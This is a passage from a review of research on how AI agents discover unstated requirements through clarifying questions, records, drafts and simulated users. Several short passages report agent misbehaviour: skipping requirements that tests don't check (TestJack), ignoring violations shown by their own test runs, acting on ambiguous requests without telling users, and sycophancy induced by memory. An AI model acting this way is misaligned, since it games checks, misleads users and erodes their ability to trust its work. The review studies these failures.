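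| When the agent learned the goal | Short tasks using online tools | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 |

In the short tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through raised success from 0.40 to 0.78, but learning it at 30% gave only about a quarter of that gain. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, until roughly halfway. Timing mattered much less in the software repairs, where even an answer at 90% was far better than none. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. In a third set of tasks, which imitated office work, the timing of the goal made no clear difference, perhaps because the agents failed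 most of them even with full information. Some groups are also small, and the first column of the table is based on 18 combinations of task and model.

Gulati and colleagues explain the effect with an upper limit on the value of an answer. If V(t) is its value at time t and C(t) is the share of the work that already depends on the missing fact, then:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose an answer about the clinic's mornings is worth 60 minutes at the start. Once three-quarters of the work depends on a wrong guess, the answer is worth at most 15 minutes. The paper defines C(t) as a share of the actions taken *so far*, which can't be quite right, because an answer would then become worthless after a single step that depended on it. The limit makes more sense if C(t) is a share of the whole job. The limit also applies only if nobody can undo the work. An agent can't unsend an email to the clinic's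 patients, but it can rewrite code, which may be why late answers still helped with software repairs.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider this too late for questions about goals. But the sessions used the imitation office tasks, where the timing of the goal hadn't mattered, so the test doesn't show that the delay was harmful. Claude also succeeded in more sessions than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), though it asked in fewer.

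An agent can often explore without committing to anything. For the clinic, it could ask what the owner hopes the site will change, read the appointment diary, and then ask about details just before building the parts that depend on them.

### Language models as interviewers

An agent that pauses mid-task usually asks about one gap at a time, whereas a requirements interview covers a whole project. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o conduct 33 requirements interviews with people, mostly computer science students, who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort from a written scenario. Reviewers found that GPT-4o made about as many common interviewing mistakes as trained student interviewers.

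With a three-sentence prompt, the chatbot fully brought out 61% of the requirements in the scenarios and partly brought out another 13%. A much longer prompt, with step-by-step guidance from research on interviewing, led to fewer mistakes but uncovered fewer requirements. With the short prompt, the chatbot also introduced more ideas of its own, such as loyalty programmes, which sometimes steered the conversation.

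In one interview, the chatbot asked how a customer would make a booking, starting from the first page. The interviewee wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot described the steps itself. A client who hasn't formed a preference might find such a suggestion useful, but if they simply agree, the specification will record the chatbot's idea as the client's requirement. When interviewees seemed short of time, the chatbot ended the conversation quickly and could skip its usual question about who else to consult (at the clinic, the receptionists).

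Shen and colleagues, who drew up the list of common interviewing mistakes, also compared single follow-up questions from GPT-4o and human interviewers. People rated GPT-4o's questions no worse for relevance, clarity and how informative the answer was likely to be. When Shen and colleagues told both GPT-4o and a human analyst to avoid a particular mistake, people thought GPT-4o had avoided it better in 68% of 128 pairs. But all the human questions in that second comparison came from one analyst, and nobody asked a client the questions to see what they would bring out.

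A model may do better still if it has a list of topics to cover. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer called OntoAgent that first reads descriptions of other websites and organises their requirements into a tree. Under "interaction", for instance, the tree might have a branch for search, with details such as filters and sorting. OntoAgent starts with the branches closest to the client's request, reorders its questions after each answer and drops any branch the client rejects.

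In 101 simulated interviews about websites, OntoAgent found 69% of the requirements that the client's request had left out. The best competing method, which adapts Shen and colleagues' list of mistakes, found 52%. GPT-5.1 found 13% without the tree and 41% with it. The model's training presumably already covered website colours and search filters, so its low score without the tree came largely from failing to ask about them.

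The difference was largest for requirements about visual style. GPT-5.1 alone found fewer than 1% of them, the best competing method found 17% and OntoAgent found 55%. This result may not carry over to the clinic's calm page, because the simulated client could describe its taste as soon as it was asked, whereas the clinic's owner would answer "clean" and "professional". Jin and colleagues also had six people with software training play clients. They rated OntoAgent's interviews above the others, but they too worked from prepared scenarios.

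### Training agents to ask better questions

Asking about the right topic doesn't help if the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing some of the information from software bug reports. A user can easily respond to "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) but probably not to "What is the middleware execution order?" Similarly, the clinic's owner could send a photo of Monday's diary but couldn't describe the structure of the database behind it.

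They trained a small model called CLARITI to ask several questions before another agent began the repair. The training rewarded it equally for four things:

- not asking about what the report already contained
- not repeating itself or using stock questions
- asking what the user could answer
- asking about the kinds of information that most affected success, above all error messages

With incomplete bug reports and no clarifying questions, the agent fixed 22.4% of 250 bugs, compared with 41.6% with the full reports. CLARITI's questions raised the rate to 36.8% and GPT-5's to 35.6%, a difference of only three bugs. Both closed around 70% to 75% of the gap between incomplete and full reports, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

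Even after training, only 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the full report. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking. A real user would also have had to read the questions they couldn't answer.

Trinh and colleagues trained a larger model with a simpler reward. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus based on the share of gaps it had filled. It learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about noticing gaps. However, each test set had only 30 tasks, and a model trained this way learns to find the kind of gap whose answer has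 already been recorded.

### Users who already have the answers

Most of these experiments use simulated users, which let researchers run thousands of conversations cheaply and test every agent with the same client. With real clients, one agent might do better than another only because its client was more talkative.

But a simulated user usually has the answers before the conversation begins. CLARITI's simulated user took them from the full bug report, and OntoAgent's from a list of hidden requirements. The students who played clients for LLMREI also had a script. In terms of the formula, these tests mostly measure whether an agent notices that its default may be wrong (a low p), while the experimenters have made sure that a good question will get a useful answer (a high q).

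The tests therefore measure how well agents recover unspoken requirements and reveal little about the other four kinds. A simulated user that can describe everything it wants has no tacit requirements. SpecBench's users choose their answers before the agent has shown them anything. The test also leaves out every question on which they have no strong preference, which is where a real client's preferences would most likely be unformed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users differ fundamentally from real ones.

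HiL-Bench has no undiscovered requirements either, because the simulated colleague has every missing fact. About a fifth of its gaps are contradictions, such as one instruction that gives administrators a special privilege and another that denies it. These resemble contested requirements, except that each has a single correct ruling on file, which the agent only needs to ask for. The owner and the receptionists, by contrast, had no ruling on refunds until they argued about it.

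The results still matter, because unspoken requirements are common and an agent that fails to ask a client who knows the answer is unlikely to do better with one who doesn't. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence that an agent could interview the clinic's owner well.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, by Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), is an exception, because real people answered questions about their own preferences. A language model questioned each person for five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. The person then judged new cases, and the model tried to predict those judgements from the conversation. For the articles and email addresses, its predictions were more accurate than those based on instructions people had written themselves, and for the bread they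 were about as accurate.

People also said answering the questions took less effort than writing instructions and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. The clinic's owner might have a similar experience if an agent asked about therapists. But people judged the cases after the conversation, so the questions may have changed the preferences the model was predicting. Li and colleagues could have tested for this by asking some people to judge the same cases both before and after the conversation.

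## Agents that infer requirements from records and past behaviour

An agent can find some requirements without asking anyone. For example, the clinic's owner wrongly trusts the attendance records, but an agent could find the fault by comparing the records with the therapists' notes.

People can also be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people 15 pairs of emails each and asked which one in each pair they would rather have an AI draft. The participants then ranked four factors that might have influenced their choices. Urgency ranked first on average but didn't predict what they chose, while the effort of writing the email did.

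A rule that weighted the four factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on people's behaviour predicted 61.3%. Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong, since people ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. Still, a designer would have predicted the choices slightly better by ignoring the rankings.

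### A retry that charges customers twice

In most tests of clarifying questions, the user already knows the missing facts. Even GDPval's shortened prompts left out only details the experts knew. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a test for cases where the user doesn't know the missing facts.

In their main example, payments at an online shop keep timing out, and the user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request sounds sensible, but the shop's logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the reply got lost. A simple retry would charge those customers twice. Liu and colleagues use the example to separate three sets of requirements:

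- *Stated requirements* are what the user asks for, based on a partial and possibly mistaken understanding. Here, the site should retry payments that time out.
- *True requirements* are what the work must do to succeed, whatever the user believes. Here, the shop must also charge each order exactly once.
- *Inferred requirements* are the agent's working estimate of the true ones. They start from the request and can change whenever the agent reads a file or runs a test.

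An agent can build the retry as requested and learn about the double charge when the user reports angry customers, or it can read the logs first and check whether an order has already been paid. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome alignment" for the ability to meet all the true requirements while the user's request is still incomplete.

The clinic owner's stated requirement is to text patients who have missed an appointment before, but the true requirement is to reach those who are likely to miss their next one. The faulty records make that harder.

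### How TiGanEval works

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as planning a machine learning experiment. Each has five true requirements, and an agent can discover all of them from the project's code, records or behaviour. Claude Opus 5 drafted the tasks from other tasks that had complete instructions, and human experts checked and repaired the drafts. The user's first request covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

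GPT-5.6-Terra plays the user. When the agent submits its work, a program privately checks the five requirements. If any fail, the simulated user learns of one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and describes the problem in a new message. The user never sees the underlying rule and is supposed to answer "I do not know" if the agent asks about something the user does not know.

The researchers ran each model under three conditions. In the *full* condition, the request includes every requirement and the agent submits once. In the *partial* condition, the agent gets the user's incomplete request, up to four submissions, and instructions to treat the user's messages as evidence and investigate the project. In the *literal* condition, the agent gets the same incomplete request, with instructions to do exactly what the user asks and infer nothing more.

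These are the percentages of tasks in which the eight frontier models met all five requirements:

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, by the fourth | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
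| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

On the first submission, the models' success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the request was partial, but this measure counts missing one requirement out of five as failure. The share of individual requirements they met fell by less, between 23 and 43 points. The instruction to investigate also raised this share, which was 16 to 34 points higher in the partial condition than in the literal one.

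Three more submissions narrowed the gap but didn't close it, partly because of the test's design. The user reports one problem after each failed submission, so an agent hears about at most three before its last attempt. In the 89% of tasks where the request covers at most one requirement, an agent that fixed only the reported problems would still miss at least one requirement, unless a single fix happened to solve two problems.

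### What the agents did with the evidence

After the first submission, the frontier models fixed 37% to 59% of reported problems by the next submission, but found no more than 18% of the remaining unreported problems by themselves. They struggled to infer a general rule from a complaint. For example, if a receptionist complains that one patient got no reminder, an agent might correct that patient's record and leave all the others wrong.

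Three models differed widely on a task in which the user wanted a nightly check that compares servers' settings with the approved ones. On its first attempt, Kimi-K3 met three of the five unstated requirements, including two it worked out from old records. GPT-5.6-Luna met only one. After the user complained that the same fault appeared several times in the morning list, Luna read records it had skipped and adopted the project's own way of tracking faults, which also met a requirement nobody had mentioned. It met all five by its fourth submission. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first and never improved, and it twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

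Liu and colleagues also tried a plan mode, in which the agent must investigate and write a plan before editing anything. None of the three models completed more tasks this way. The share of individual requirements met rose by 4 points for Luna, but fell by 13 points for Kimi-K3 and 11 for DeepSeek. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the job. A plan mode that required more exploration might do better.

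The researchers then examined 100 failed attempts in the partial condition, including some by four smaller models:

| Main reason for failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule in place of the one in the project | 25 |
| The agent's own test run showed the violation, but it didn't fix it | 21 |
| It fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| It followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
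| It never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| It broke something that already worked | 4 |
| It broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

More than half of the breakdowns came from the smaller models. Most of the other failures involved evidence that the agent had seen or could easily have found. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding tests, suggests one reason for this is that an agent trained to pass tests may recognise an implicit requirement and still skip it, because its training doesn't reward anything the tests don't check.

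The agents did worse on research tasks than on software tasks even when the request was complete, and missing information lowered their research scores more. On the first partial submission, the frontier models earned 56% to 81% of their complete-request score on software but only 30% to 66% on research. A mistake in software often shows up when the agent runs the program, whereas an experiment with a missing control group runs without an error. The clinic's attendance fault is more like the research case, because it wouldn't cause an error message.

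TiGanEval gives no results for human engineers, so it can't show whether a person would have found more. It also tested no Claude models and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6. Because the researchers built every task around a gap, the size of the drop doesn't show how often gaps occur in ordinary work.

### How often the answer is already there

Liu and colleagues studied 100 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, with an average of 17 user messages each. Human annotators judged that 56% of the first instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred before the user mentioned them.

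For the second figure, the annotators counted anything that had appeared by that point in the session, including errors and results from the agent's own work, so an agent couldn't necessarily have known half of the missing requirements at the start. They also knew what the user went on to ask for, which makes clues easier to spot. The agent would still have needed the user for the other 48%.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested similar inferences in everyday tasks on a simulated phone. Someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want it to delete the only copy of something important, and the agent can check whether a backup exists. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this figure too measures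 performance on difficult cases.

### Requirements hidden in interviews

Records of what people said can also contain requirements that nobody asked for. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, built a system called LENS and tried it on 12 interviews at the cybersecurity company eSentire. Each lasted about an hour. LENS works in two steps, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

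1. It extracts the requirements that people stated outright.
2. It combines the transcript with a description of the company's software tools and suggests further requirements, each with a reason and a link to the relevant passage.

According to one interview, staff spent two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls. Nobody asked for a change, but LENS suggested that software transcribe the calls and check their quality.

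LENS found all the stated requirements in the transcripts, and 73% of those it listed were correct, for a combined score of 84.4%. That score is from the best of four model settings tested on the same transcripts, so it may be slightly too high. Two-thirds of the errors came from treating a description of manual work as a request to automate it.

Two experts at eSentire, who were not authors of the paper, rated 104 unstated requirements that LENS had suggested. On average, they thought 75% would save at least a moderate amount of time. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One expected a large time saving from 57% of the suggestions and the other from 27%. They also complained that many suggestions lacked technical detail or required a tool to do something it couldn't do.

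The ratings measure what the experts expected, since nobody had built the suggestions. Sivakumar and colleagues define a latent requirement as a plausible opportunity for software, and the work might succeed without that software. They present the results as material for further conversations with stakeholders.

Those conversations matter at the clinic, where a receptionist might mention phoning every new patient before their first appointment. LENS could easily suggest an automatic message instead, which would save time, but patients who worry that treatment will hurt would lose the receptionist's reassurance.

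### Rules in experts' decisions

Experts' decisions may reveal more than their explanations do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how mathematics tutors respond to children's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to write down the experts' reasoning as a series of steps. They compared these steps with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

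In one experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to new mistakes. Its replies scored 0.246 points higher out of ten with the guide based on the experts' behaviour than with the one based on the interviews. In another, about 90 people per guide, none of whom had tutored mathematics, read the guide and wrote their own replies. The behaviour-based guide brought their scores 0.517 points closer to the experts' than the interview-based guide did.

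GPT-4o gave the scores in both experiments. Eight human tutors rated a sample of 40 replies as a check, but nobody measured whether children learned more. GPT-4o's replies with the behaviour-based guidance scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies. This could be because GPT-4o's replies were better or because it scores its own writing more favourably.

The advantage was clearest in how caring the replies were. GPT-4o's guide had separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and giving encouragement, while the interview framework listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. So the experts had put encouragement into words, but the framework gave it less prominence. This is weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than the paper's title implies.

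The receptionists may follow a similar rule when they decide which callers to fit in. They might say they go by how much pain the patient is in, but two years of diary entries and call notes might show that they nearly always make room for people who can't sleep. An agent could ask them whether that rule is right. If it copied the pattern without asking, it could also copy a habit of favouring patients the receptionists know.

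### Preferences in earlier writing

An agent can also learn someone's taste from things they have already made. Buddy used summaries of past conversations in this way. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, describe a method called PROSE that works from people's writing:

1. The agent does a writing task that the user has also done, such as summarising an article.
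2. It compares the two versions and revises its description of what the user prefers.
3. It writes a new version from that description and compares again, up to five times.
4. It splits the description into separate preferences and drops any that the user's other writing doesn't support.

PROSE scored about 73 on a scale where 0 means knowing nothing about the user's preferences and 100 means being told them exactly. An earlier method, CIPHER, scored 40. But just showing the model the user's writing scored 84, and combining that with PROSE scored 88. The advantage of a written description is that the user can read and correct it.

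GPT-4o played users with preset preferences, and language models scored the results. Sixteen people also compared the results, and they preferred the combined method to the writing samples alone 69.4% of the time and to CIPHER 91.8% of the time. None of them judged an imitation of their own writing, so the study doesn't show whether real users would recognise themselves in the output. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues warn that people may feel such inferences invade their privacy, and say developers should make them only with explicit consent.

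*MapSatisfyBench* (2026) uses what people did before and after searching a map service to work out what they wanted. This is a good way to build a test, but an agent answering the search can see only what the user did before it.

### What records leave out

Breaux and Singhal point out that people rarely write down tacit knowledge, so language models see little of it in training and are likely to do poorly on questions about it. An organisation's own files may help, but they are incomplete too. The clinic's files don't describe a page that feels calm, and its diary shows the patients whom the receptionists squeezed in but not those who phoned, heard there was nothing free and gave up. An agent that used the diary to decide how many appointments to keep free would therefore keep too few.

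Past choices can also fit several rules. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a system trained on somebody's past judgements could match all of them and still get a new case wrong. Suppose the owner has approved three pages, all with pale backgrounds and very little text. An agent could conclude that the owner likes brevity and produce the kind of confirmation message that the owner called cold.

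Krentsel and colleagues also warn that agents can invent requirements. If nobody at the clinic has ever booked more than six weeks ahead, an agent might make six weeks the limit, even though the only reason was that the old paper diary didn't go any further.

Preferences change as well. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) tests agents on users whose preferences have changed, such as someone who used to write journal entries from a fixed template and now prefers to write freely. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests whether an agent taking over a project can reconstruct its current requirements from old messages and other evidence. An agent that joined the clinic's project late would find early messages in which the owner demanded payment in advance, and would need to notice that a new rule replaced this one at the later meeting.

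Agents with a memory of the user tend to apply it too widely. In *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests for this, adding memory lowered agents' scores by 26% to 61%. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that memory also made agents more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, raising the failure rate on this measure from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%. An agent that remembered that the owner trusted the attendance records might be less likely to question them.

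### Acting on an inference

Suppose two clinics have identical files, and receptionists at both have always assigned whichever therapist was free. After seeing the options, one owner would want a menu of therapists and the other wouldn't. An agent that only reads the files cannot tell the clinics apart, however capable it is. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if everything an agent may read is the same in two situations, it is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question.

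They propose that an agent should act only if each assumption behind the action meets at least one of three conditions:

- The agent has seen evidence that settles it.
- The user has answered a question about it.
- The agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone.

To see whether agents behave this way, Zhao and colleagues gave them requests such as cancelling a flight for Sophia Silva when two reservations had that name. When the search showed one reservation but reported two matches, 23 of 36 earlier agents acted on the request in more than half of their runs. When it showed both reservations, only six did. Three newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) never acted in either case, but they acted at least 93% of the time when the search returned one reservation with no sign of another, so their caution depended on the search results indicating a second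 match.

Users can help an agent catch a false assumption by stating it. When people asked agents to delete a folder and added that it was empty, although the record listed one item, the agents went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% without that remark. The claim apparently gave them something to check. An owner who writes "our attendance records are accurate" might therefore help an agent more than one who assumes it without saying so.

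Being able to undo an action doesn't protect the user if the agent keeps quiet. In a test with 13 earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often when they could reverse the action. Of the 12 that acted when a second match existed, 11 told the user about the second match in at most half of those runs.

At the clinic, the agent can use the therapists' notes to answer the attendance question. It could build the page without a menu of therapists if it told the owner why and made the menu easy to add. The clinic's past refunds might show that receptionists nearly always gave the money back, but that pattern reflects only their side of a disagreement. An agent that turned it into a rule would decide in the receptionists' favour before the owner knew about the disagreement.

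## Agents that show drafts and learn from the response

If the agent can't determine from the clinic's files or by asking directly whether patients should choose their therapist, it can show the owner a draft and learn from the reaction.

### What to show, and what it costs to review

An agent can produce drafts very cheaply, but the owner still has to look at them. At the clinic, the agent could show four things:

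| What the agent shows | What it might bring out | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A rough version of one page | Missing steps or fields | Look for a minute or two and imagine the rest |
| Contrasting versions | Whether a page feels calm, whether to have a menu of therapists | Compare them (one pair for two versions, ten pairs for five) |
| A trial run on last week's appointments | The faulty attendance records | Check the results with someone who remembers the week |
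| A list of the agent's assumptions | Choices the owner didn't know the agent had made | Read every line and decide which ones matter |

The trial run takes the most effort to review, but the agent can shorten the review by picking out odd cases, such as patients marked as attending on days when the therapist wrote no notes. The contrasting versions also take some time, but in the invented figures from earlier, showing the form with and without a menu was worth 105 minutes more than asking about it.

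The list of assumptions is quick to read but easy to skim. Anyone at the clinic would agree with "the attendance records are accurate" without much thought, so the agent should start with the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong, and explain how it checked them.

When the owner corrects a draft, the assumption behind it may need to change too. *StoryEnsemble* (Suh, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a design tool that links four stages, which are descriptions of users, their problems, possible solutions and scenarios. If a designer edits a scenario, the tool can revise the earlier stages to match. The ten people who tried it could move quickly between the stages.

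### Choosing examples that provoke a response

Pearl Pu, Boi Faltings and Paolo Viappiani developed a method called example-critiquing for people searching a large collection, such as flats to rent. People often remember a preference only when they see an option that violates it. A system that shows only the closest matches to what they have already said may never prompt them. The method has five steps:

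1. The user states a few preferences, such as a booking form with few screens.
2. The system shows the options that fit those preferences best.
3. It adds suggestions, which are options that don't fit best now but could if the user turned out to have one more preference.
4. The user picks an option or criticises one, for example by saying, "I like that patients can choose their therapist here."
5. The system adds this preference to its model of the user and repeats the process until the user is satisfied.

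To choose suggestions in step 3, the system estimates how likely each option is to become a good choice. Suppose form A has two screens and forms B, C and D have three. B also has a menu of therapists, and C shows prices. The system estimates a 40% chance that the owner has an unstated view on menus, and assumes that half of the owners with a view would want one. B's chance is then half of 40%, or 20%. If only 10% of owners have a view on prices, and half of those want them shown, C's chance is 5%. D's chance is zero because it has nothing that A lacks. The system therefore shows A as the best match and B as the suggestion.

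In a 2006 paper, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu reported that such suggestions improved people's chances of finding the item they most preferred by up to 78%. But the system needs an advance list of the features people might care about. If none of the forms leaves gaps for urgent patients, the suggestions won't remind the owner of them.

### Learning from a small correction

Example-critiquing relies on the user to say what is wrong. In coactive learning, which Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2012, the user only has to make the proposal a little better and doesn't have to explain the change.

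1. The agent describes each possible draft y with a list of numbers, φ(y), and scores it by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The weights, w, are its current estimate of what the user values.
2. It shows the draft with the highest score.
3. The user returns an improved draft, ȳ, or leaves the original alone.
4. The agent updates its weights: new w = old w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y).

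Take the confirmation message that the clinic's owner found cold. Suppose the agent describes messages by how much they explain and how brief they are, and starts with weights of 0.1 for explanation and 1.0 for brevity.

| Message | Explanation, brevity | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, time and reference number | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Also the therapist's name and one sentence about the visit | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
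| A full explanation of the visit | 1, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The agent shows the first message, and the owner adds the therapist's name and a sentence. The update raises the weight for explanation by 0.5, to 0.6, and lowers the weight for brevity by 0.3, to 0.7. The second message now scores highest, so the agent will use it next time.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved a limit on the agent's average regret, which is how much worse its drafts are than the best available ones, as judged by the user's true weights w\*. After T rounds:

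average regret ≤ (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) ÷ (αT) + 2R‖w\*‖ ÷ (α√T)

Here α is the share of the possible improvement that the user's corrections are supposed to achieve, and ξₜ is how far the correction in round t falls short of that. R is the greatest length of any vector φ(y), and ‖w\*‖ is the length of w\*. If the corrections are consistently good, the limit shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes four times as many rounds.

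If the owner's true weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the owner always returns the best message, the limit is about 2.04 ÷ √T. The worst of the three messages is only 0.10 worse than the best, so the limit guarantees nothing until after round 416. The agent may learn much faster, as it did in the example, but the guarantee is more useful to a search engine with thousands of queries than to a clinic with one website.

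The guarantee also assumes that w\* stays the same. If the owner later decides that the bare message was better, no single set of weights fits both the old corrections and the new ones. The mismatch goes into the ξ terms, and the average regret may never reach zero. Old corrections also make the agent slower to adapt. With weights of 0.6 and 0.7, a single edit back to the bare message would change its choice. If a long history had raised the weights to 6 and 7, it would take three such edits. An agent could count old corrections less, but it would then also forget preferences that hadn't changed.

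Nor does the agent learn anything when the owner overlooks a missing menu and leaves the form as it is.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Developers usually train language models on ratings of single replies, which favours replies that look finished. During training, *CollabLLM* (2025) instead has a simulated user continue the conversation several times from each possible reply, and rewards the reply with the average score of the resulting conversations. Suppose a finished page leads to conversations that score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, because it was right once and needed long corrections twice. A reply showing two rough pages might lead to a score of 0.7 every time. The finished page averages 0.5, so the model learns to show the two rough pages.

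In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

*STaR-GATE* (2024) trains a model to ask a simulated person questions. A second model, which knows the person's preferences, writes a good final answer, and the training reinforces questions that make the first model more likely to produce that answer. After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks, but no real users took part.

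Jo and colleagues' Fantasia paper tested both models on realistic requests for help with writing, education and personal advice. CollabLLM frequently gave complete, polished answers before the user had made the important decisions. STaR-GATE tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary questions, which delayed any useful help. The trial was small, the researchers judged the results themselves, and the paper reports no counts.

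Kim and colleagues, who built DiscoverLLM, found a different problem with CollabLLM, which asked simulated users questions they couldn't answer. In their creative writing test, CollabLLM helped users discover 37.3% of the wishes that counted towards the score, slightly fewer than the 38.2% for the model it was based on. CollabLLM may ask too much on some tasks and finish too early on others.

DiscoverLLM's simulated user can ask only for what it has already discovered it wants. The model gets one point for each new wish it helps the user discover, either by asking about it directly or by showing something that satisfies it, and can lose up to one point for a long reply. Showing related options that don't quite match also helps, because seeing a few wrong ones can move the user closer to discovering a wish.

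With this training, Qwen3-8B, a small model, brought out 45.2% of the wishes in creative writing, compared with 39.0% when it only had instructions to help users explore. The untrained model nearly always kept revising one draft. An early version of the trained model made the opposite mistake and kept offering options. The best version switched between offering options and developing one of them.

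Kim and colleagues also tested a version of the model with 75 real people. In the DiscoverLLM group, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions. If the groups were the same size, the gap between 84% and 80% would be one person. People reached high satisfaction sooner with DiscoverLLM, but some found its options overwhelming.

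### Finding out which task the user means

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested whether 14 models could work out what a user wanted before starting the task. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden.) A simulated user who wanted a toy excavator might start with "I need something to keep him busy" and get more specific as the conversation went on. When the model was ready to start, it had to rank 15 possible tasks.

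Given the vaguest requests, the models put the right task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computing tasks, compared with about 7% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after one or two turns, but longer conversations didn't guarantee a better result. The smallest Qwen model took six to eight turns and was right only 16% of the time in shopping. These scores may understate what current agents can do, because Dai and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, and newer models are more capable.

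Fifty people then played the assistant for five products, starting from more specific requests. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. With so few products and sessions, that lead could be due to chance. The more informative result is that the models' median score rose from about 25% to 49.5% when Dai and colleagues gave them the people's conversations to read. The models could work out the right product from a good conversation but had trouble holding such a conversation themselves.

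The researchers also replaced the simulated user with real people, and the assistants' scores barely changed (40.9% with people and 42.0% with the simulation). But these people described tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. The similar scores support using simulated users to test assistants on unspoken requirements, but don't show that simulated users behave like someone who is still making up their mind.

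### Several rounds of revision

In *Asuka-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents vague requests for 50 websites, such as a shop with a product list and a basket. After each version, an automated tester used the site in a browser, and a language model playing the user described what had failed. GPT-5.4 passed 57% of the tests (weighted by difficulty) on its first version, 82% on its second and 90% on its third. Even so, only 52% of its websites passed every test.

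The researchers compared this with giving agents the full specification and one attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68% with the full specification and 89% when it started from a vague request and had three rounds. All six models in the comparison did better with the three rounds. But three attempts would probably beat one even without new information, and no agent got three attempts with the full specification. The simulated user also had a tester who tried everything, while the clinic's owner would probably click through a few pages and stop.

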